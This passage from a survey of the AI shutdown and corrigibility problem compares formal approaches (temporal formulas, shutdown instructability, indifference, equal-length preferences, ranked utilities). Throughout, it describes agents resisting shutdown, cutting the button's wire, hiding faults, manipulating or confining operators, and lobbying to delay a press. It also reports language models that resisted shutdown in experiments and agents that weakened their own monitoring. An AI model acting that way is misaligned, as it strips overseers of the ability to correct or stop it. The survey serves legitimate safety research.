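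Both depend on what p and o mean. A press should count only if it comes from somebody with authority. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests by inserting a request to stop, and lets the agent check the request's digital signature. Without that check, an agent that carries on may be resisting its operators or may distrust a message that anyone could have written.

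"Off" is harder to define. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt point out in *Human Control* that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that it achieves little if the system has already passed its work to other agents. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats shutdown as reaching one of a set of safe states. A designer can restrict this set to states where the agent has shut down harmlessly, but someone still has to identify them.

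The requirement also covers altering the agent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) argues that designers mainly need an agent that quickly accepts authorised changes to its goal, because the new goal can then include whatever steps make stopping safe. We could write this as "whenever operators send an authorised update, the agent acts on it within two steps". We specify "acts on it" because an agent could otherwise store the new goal and keep following the old one.

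A temporal objective can give an agent a reason to resist an update to that objective. Suppose c means "the wire is intact", and operators discover that the button can jam while the wire is fine. They want to install a better definition of c, but doing so disconnects the button for one step. Under the old definition, that step violates G c (the requirement that c hold at every step), so an agent that maximises the probability of G c has a reason to refuse the update. The designer can avoid this by letting operators release the agent from c for one named installation, but must think of this before the agent starts.

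### Not manipulating people

A formula over a single trajectory can require that every statement the agent makes to its operators is true. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a similar rule into one part of the agent's utility, which is +1 if all the agent's messages are true and −1 otherwise. An agent that sends no messages also gets +1. A designer could add a rule that the agent must report any fault it detects at the next step, but the agent could still bury the report in a thousand pages of accurate detail.

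Comparing trajectories, as hyperproperties do, can show whether the agent's conduct changed the operators' decision, but the requirement forbids the *attempt* to manipulate. The comparison would miss a lie that the operators didn't believe, and it could flag an honest mistake that changed their decision. Carey and Everitt note that capturing the original requirement directly would probably take a formal definition of intent. They define their own condition by behaviour, which is easier to test because nobody has to examine the agent's internals.

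### Repairing safety measures

A separate rule such as G(¬c → X c) can require the agent to mend the wire, and counting violations gives it a reason to do so quickly. The original requirement also accepts a report to the programmers in place of a repair. If n means "the agent tells people that the button is out of action", we might write

G(¬c → X (c ∨ n)).

In the button example, an agent can satisfy this formula by staying in Disconnected and sending a notice at every step. It then keeps its doubled output without ever repairing the wire. A notice should therefore be enough only when the agent cannot repair the wire itself, a condition that again depends on what is possible rather than on what happens.

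### Successors and self-modification

LTL uses a fixed list of labels, so it has no separate label for each agent that might exist later. Suppose the agent in Working can launch a copy of itself on another computer, where no button exists. The original wire stays intact, so G c remains true even though no one can control the copy. A designer can redefine c as "a working button controls this agent and every agent descended from it". G c then covers the copy too, if the labelling function can recognise a descendant.

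Holtman uses a simulated car factory to show how hard this can be. An agent makes petrol cars, and when people no longer want them, they press a button that tells it to stop. The agent can build a second assembly line under a sub-agent, with or without a stop function, for the same price. With the right terms in its reward, it chooses the stoppable line. But the reward counts only finished cars, so it gives the agent no reason to choose a stoppable line if that line makes petrol engines. Holtman also imagines a hobby club that the agent subsidises, where people meet to build engines for its cars. Once the button is pressed, the agent would probably stop the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club.

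Byrnes considered the objection that an AI might modify itself to stop being corrigible, or build a successor that isn't. Byrnes answered that a capable AI would do either because it had planned to, and such a plan would score very poorly on "the humans will remain in control". This reply holds for an agent that judges plans by its present objective. In the button example, such an agent will reject a plan to install software that later cuts the wire, because the plan violates G c.

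A temporal objective must give human control enough weight to keep the agent corrigible. Holtman simulated an agent that could accept extra petrol cars in exchange for giving up the part of its reward that made it corrigible. It refused an offer of four cars and accepted an offer of six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

Byrnes acknowledged that the answer doesn't cover an AI that makes such a change by accident. Suppose each software update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing the agent's concern for control without anybody noticing. After 1,000 updates, the chance that this has happened at least once is 63%. The altered agent no longer scores its plans on human control, so it has no reason to undo the change.

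The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes his view that training which rewards deference may make corrigibility a stable attractor, meaning the system returns to it after a small disturbance. If people and the agent together repair the damage with probability 0.1 at each later update, the agent is corrigible about 99% of the time in the long run. Repair depends on whether a slightly damaged agent still wants it or at least allows it. Even with repair, G c would be false from the first lapse onward. The attractor could provide something closer to G F c with short gaps.

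### Protecting human control too well

A commenter on Byrnes's post worried that an AI with this preference would seize the future and steer it into states where humans *have to* remain in control. Suppose, in the button example, that c requires an operator on duty, and the only operator resigns with probability 0.001 per day. Finding a replacement takes a day, during which nobody can press the button. If the agent leaves the operator free to resign, the probability that control lasts a full year without a gap is 69%. If it locks the operator in, the probability is close to 100%.

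The natural reply is that a prisoner isn't in control, so c should be false when the operator is locked in. The agent then does better to recruit a second operator, which raises the probability to about 99.96%. A third operator raises it further, and so does a fortified building. If control has strict priority over output, the agent never has enough protection, like the agent in an earlier section that guarded its wire and did no work. Holtman warns that an agent with too high a penalty for changes to its reward function will divert resources to defences against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites.

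Such an agent is also easy to blackmail. In Holtman's factory, a petrol car is worth 2 and the penalty is 10,000. An attacker who threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars will get them if the agent thinks there is more than a 0.04% chance that the attacker will follow through.

A designer could set a threshold, so that further protection stops counting once control is, say, 99.9% likely to last the year. Byrnes mentioned a threshold as one possibility, and suggested combining control with a concept such as "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended". The second idea would rule out the locked door if the agent has learned the concept correctly.

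Another option is to restrict only the agent's own actions. The formula G ¬d, where d means "the agent disables the button", gives the agent no reason to detain an operator or defend the building, but also no reason to mend a wire that somebody else has broken. Meeting the repair requirement means making the agent care about the state of the button as well as its own conduct, which also creates the danger of overprotection. A narrow duty to report damage, with repairs only on request, seems the safer compromise.

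### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define human control by cause and effect. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking, which might manipulate the person into staying or open a new window when told to stop. In the general model, the agent first acts, the person then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent responds. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

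- Obedience: if the person requested shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents would shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse on average than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Obedience concerns what would happen if somebody set the request to "shut down", even if nobody ever does. An agent therefore cannot satisfy it vacuously by keeping people away from the button, the way it can satisfy G(p → X G o).

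Carey and Everitt prove that, on average, such an agent benefits the person or at least does no harm. When continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping is not harmful.

An obedient agent with vigilant operators can still fail the condition of caution. Suppose an agent is sound with probability 0.9 and faulty otherwise. Letting it run is worth 10 if it is sound and −50 if it is faulty, and stopping it is worth 0. If operators can see the fault and stop a faulty agent, the average value is 9. But if the agent has made itself indispensable, so that stopping it is worth −100, the operators will leave it running even when it is faulty, because −50 is better than −100.

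The definition gives less protection against hidden faults. If operators cannot tell a sound agent from a faulty one, letting it run is worth 4 on average, so vigilance does not require them to stop it. An agent that hides its faults can therefore meet all three conditions, although its secrecy leaves the operators worse off by 5. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information, but this claim seems too strong under their definition. The theorem still holds, because 4 is more than 0. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the agent may manipulate people about other things, for example by curing cancer while manipulating them into giving it more computing power.

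A further theorem connects the definition with control. Obedience and vigilance together guarantee that if people's values changed, and their requests changed accordingly, the outcome would still be at least as good as shutdown, provided people remained vigilant. No policy can guarantee this without obedience and vigilance. An agent that correctly guesses what people want and ignores what they say can be just as beneficial, but it fails if they come to value being obeyed.

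Applying the definition requires the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both refer to it. Carey and Everitt note that a designer who had this function could build an agent to maximise it. Someone could turn the three conditions into labels and require them at every step, but the labels would contain the entire definition.

### Why one goal cannot welcome every correction

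Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, used a small model to show why corrigibility conflicts with ordinary goals. An agent acts for ten steps and receives a reward R that depends only on whether it ends in state A, B or C. People intend to correct the agent early, which will send it to A, but the agent can disable the correction and choose its own final state.

Accepting a correction towards A is optimal only if R(A) is at least as high as R(B) and R(C). If the agent should also accept corrections towards B and C, the same condition must hold for R(B) and R(C), so all three rewards must be equal and the agent has no goal. A designer could add a bonus for being corrected, but then the agent would gain by manipulating people into correcting it when they would otherwise leave it alone.

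This argument does not apply to G ¬d, which depends on what the agent did as well as the state it ended up in. Turner considered such a penalty for the disabling action and thought it might help, but called it a hacky prohibition and not a deep solution. Earlier sections described many ways around individual rules, which supports that judgement.

Turner found another partial workaround, attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown, preventing the shutdown is a large change, so the penalty discourages it, though Turner reports that this works only in a narrow range of situations. Like the modal rewards that Skalse and Abate studied, the penalty depends on what is possible in the environment.

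### Paying the agent for what it loses

An agent resists shutdown because it would lose future reward, so a designer can use an indifference method, which compensates the agent for that loss. In Holtman's factory, each petrol car is worth 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. People press the button after six steps if the agent doesn't interfere. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for a later press. If each act of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps, people never press the button during the factory's 25-step life.

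Holtman's correction adds a payment at the moment of the press:

value of continuing under the old reward − value of continuing under the new one.

The agent then expects the same total reward whenever the button press comes. In the simulations, it stopped lobbying and switched to electric cars after six steps. The agent calculates the compensating reward itself because a fixed one would have to be exactly the right size. Holtman found that when the reward for electric cars after the press was slightly too low, the agent lobbied to delay the press, and when it was slightly too high, the agent lobbied for an earlier one.

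In the button example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that works undisturbed forever earns 10. If the designer also brings its total to 10 when the button is pressed, the agent earns 10 however likely a press is. This removes the motive of the agents that blocked access to the button, hid their faults or sent unreadable reports to avoid losing output, which no formula for single trajectories did.

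But cutting the wire still earns 18, because output doubles in Disconnected. Holtman reports the same limitation in an agent that disabled or pressed the button if doing so raised production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and left the button alone if production fell by 1%. It might therefore help to combine the methods by giving G c priority and including compensation in the reward for output. Honest and unreadable reports would then tie, and a small penalty for unreadable ones would break the tie in favour of honest ones.

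An indifferent agent plans as if the shutdown button will never be pressed, so it neglects equipment that it will need only after the press. In one simulation, it would not give up a single car to prevent a foreseeable failure of the electric-car line. Holtman added a sixth requirement to the technical list, that the agent must maintain whatever it needs for shutdown to be minimally successful, and enforced it with a large penalty.

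Holtman concludes, partly by proof and partly by argument, that the resulting agent meets all six requirements if it can preserve its reward function and the environment responds the same way whichever reward function is installed. The conclusion also relies on physical measures that make the button hard to disable, and on the expectation that advanced agents will prefer sub-agents that can be stopped. Carey and Everitt later wrote that no algorithm so far satisfies all the criteria in the 2015 paper. The two assessments are partly compatible because Holtman uses the technical list, which has no general ban on deception.

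### Preferences between trajectories of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes to remove the agent's preference about when it shuts down. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories with the same number of steps before shutdown. Preference is defined by behaviour here, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

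The agent may prefer a short trajectory with an extra paperclip to the same trajectory without it, but it must lack a preference between either of these and a long trajectory. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because both short trajectories would need the same number as the long one but different numbers from each other.

Thornley's condition concerns how the agent would choose between pairs of trajectories, so no single trajectory can satisfy or violate it. It therefore cannot be a utility on trajectories or a formula like G c, which is true or false of each trajectory by itself. A hyperproperty also compares trajectories, but only those that a system produces, so it does not cover what the agent would choose if it had other options.

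This doesn't mean that the agent tosses a coin whenever it could resist shutdown. Together with some further conditions, Thornley derives that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown. Suppose the agent in the button example can also break down by chance, so that every length is possible whether or not the wire is intact. Its total output, without discounting, is then:

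| Steps before shutdown | Leave the wire alone | Cut it, output stays at 1 | Cut it, output rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 198 |

If cutting the wire only prolongs the agent's life, Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because cutting loses one step of output at every length of life. An ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would cut it, since that raises its total discounted output from 50 to about 99. But if disconnection also doubles output, cutting is better at every length above two steps, and Thornley's agent cuts the wire too. The method removes survival as a motive for disabling the button but leaves other motives in place.

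*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that such an agent treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed even when the probability is very small. For example, if the command fails one time in a million, the agent may spend its last step preparing to keep operating.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the loss in performance. In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Training rewarded them for varying the length of their trajectories, and they learned to do so while collecting nearly the maximum number of coins for each length. In Thorstad's example, the agent has two steps, or five if it presses the button. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time, and would press it no more often if the extra steps offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge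 that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The loss matters most where people would be glad for the agent to keep running.

### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, leaving the off-switch as it is, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but implements it as a weighted sum, with the higher weights large enough to outweigh everything below them. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest irreversible effect scores −0.5, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet the stated conditions.

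For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, sends only true messages and avoids irreversible effects. A second theorem bounds the probability of failure when learning is imperfect. With the weights above, that probability is at most 3.2 times a combined measure of error in the learned utilities and in planning, so it is at most 3.2% when the error is 0.01.

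The agent must ask before every action. At one action every five seconds, an operator would have to judge 720 requests an hour, which encourages approving them without thought. The switch utility also penalises *any* change in the probability that the switch works, so the agent is penalised as much for mending a broken switch as for breaking a working one. Nayebi works from the technical list, which does not require the agent to make repairs.

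The theorem for many rounds is much weaker and gives almost no assurance about an agent that plans ahead. It assumes that the safety margins exceed a quantity proportional to γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the sum of the weights is more than four times that weight, so this assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 0.1, the theorem multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds, in addition to a factor for the margins.

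Nayebi also models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1, and proves that the probability of the meter passing a given level is below 1. For a level of 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, the upper bound on that probability is 99.99%.

When the agent creates a sub-agent, it copies the five utilities into it unchanged. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can then alter the copy, no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program halts, and whether a program halts is undecidable in general. The result covers arbitrary programs, but for a finite environment and a policy with finite memory, a model checker can still decide whether G c always holds. Nayebi shows that checks over a fixed number of steps are also feasible, though passing one establishes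 only that control lasts until the deadline.

### Shutdown in given circumstances

Thorstad narrows the problem to three requirements: an agent must shut down on request in specified circumstances, must not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad sets aside requirements concerning deception, repair and preserving control as the system changes. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage a request.

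If k means "the specified circumstances hold", the shutdown rule becomes

G((k ∧ p) → X G o).

This is easier to satisfy, because the agent may ignore any press outside those circumstances. As a specification it is weak because somebody has to judge k. If the agent is the judge, it can disobey when it fails to recognise the danger. But Thorstad aims to test arguments that shutdown is difficult, and the narrower problem is the right one for that.

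Thornley proves that an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent a press, assuming the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. An agent that cares about human requests violates this assumption, since it can prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop once somebody has asked. Thorstad compares it to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A temporal objective such as G c also violates the assumption, because a history in which the agent cut the button's wire scores lower than one in which it did not.

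Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. A similar reply is that an agent uncertain about what people want would treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. *The Veto Variable* points out that such an agent defers less if it is overconfident or the human is irrational.

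The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models worked on math problems and learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and a stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. No run involved serious harm, so Thorstad concludes that the study provides little support for fears of catastrophe.

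That conclusion fits the experiment, but clear instructions are a fragile safeguard. The study used models from 2025, and the more recent OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. *ShutdownMod* tells agents how to verify a request but still records cases of non-compliance, and some agents said they were giving priority to the task.

### Requirements and approaches

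| Approach | Accept correction | Don't manipulate | Repair safety measures | Stay correctable through change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal formulas | Shutdown, given the right labels; updates need their own rule | Only by comparison with a chosen standard of fair influence | Yes, with a separate rule, at the risk of overprotection | Only if the label for control covers every successor |
| Shutdown instructability (*Human Control*) | Yes, including requests that nobody makes | Partly; hidden faults can pass | Yes, as far as shutdown depends on it | Sub-agents must shut down too |
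| Indifference (Holtman) | Yes, under assumptions about the agent and its environment | Removes the gain from changing the time of a press | Maintains what shutdown needs | Protects its own reward function; sub-agents with partial tasks remain open |
| Equal-length preferences (Thornley) | Removes the motive of survival | Removes the same motive for manipulation | No rule | No rule |
| Five ranked utilities (Nayebi) | Proved for one round | Forbids false statements but allows silence | Penalises repair of a broken switch | Sub-agents inherit the utilities; later tampering is undecidable in general |
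| Given circumstances (Thorstad) | Only in those circumstances | Forbids preventing requests there | Set aside | Set aside |
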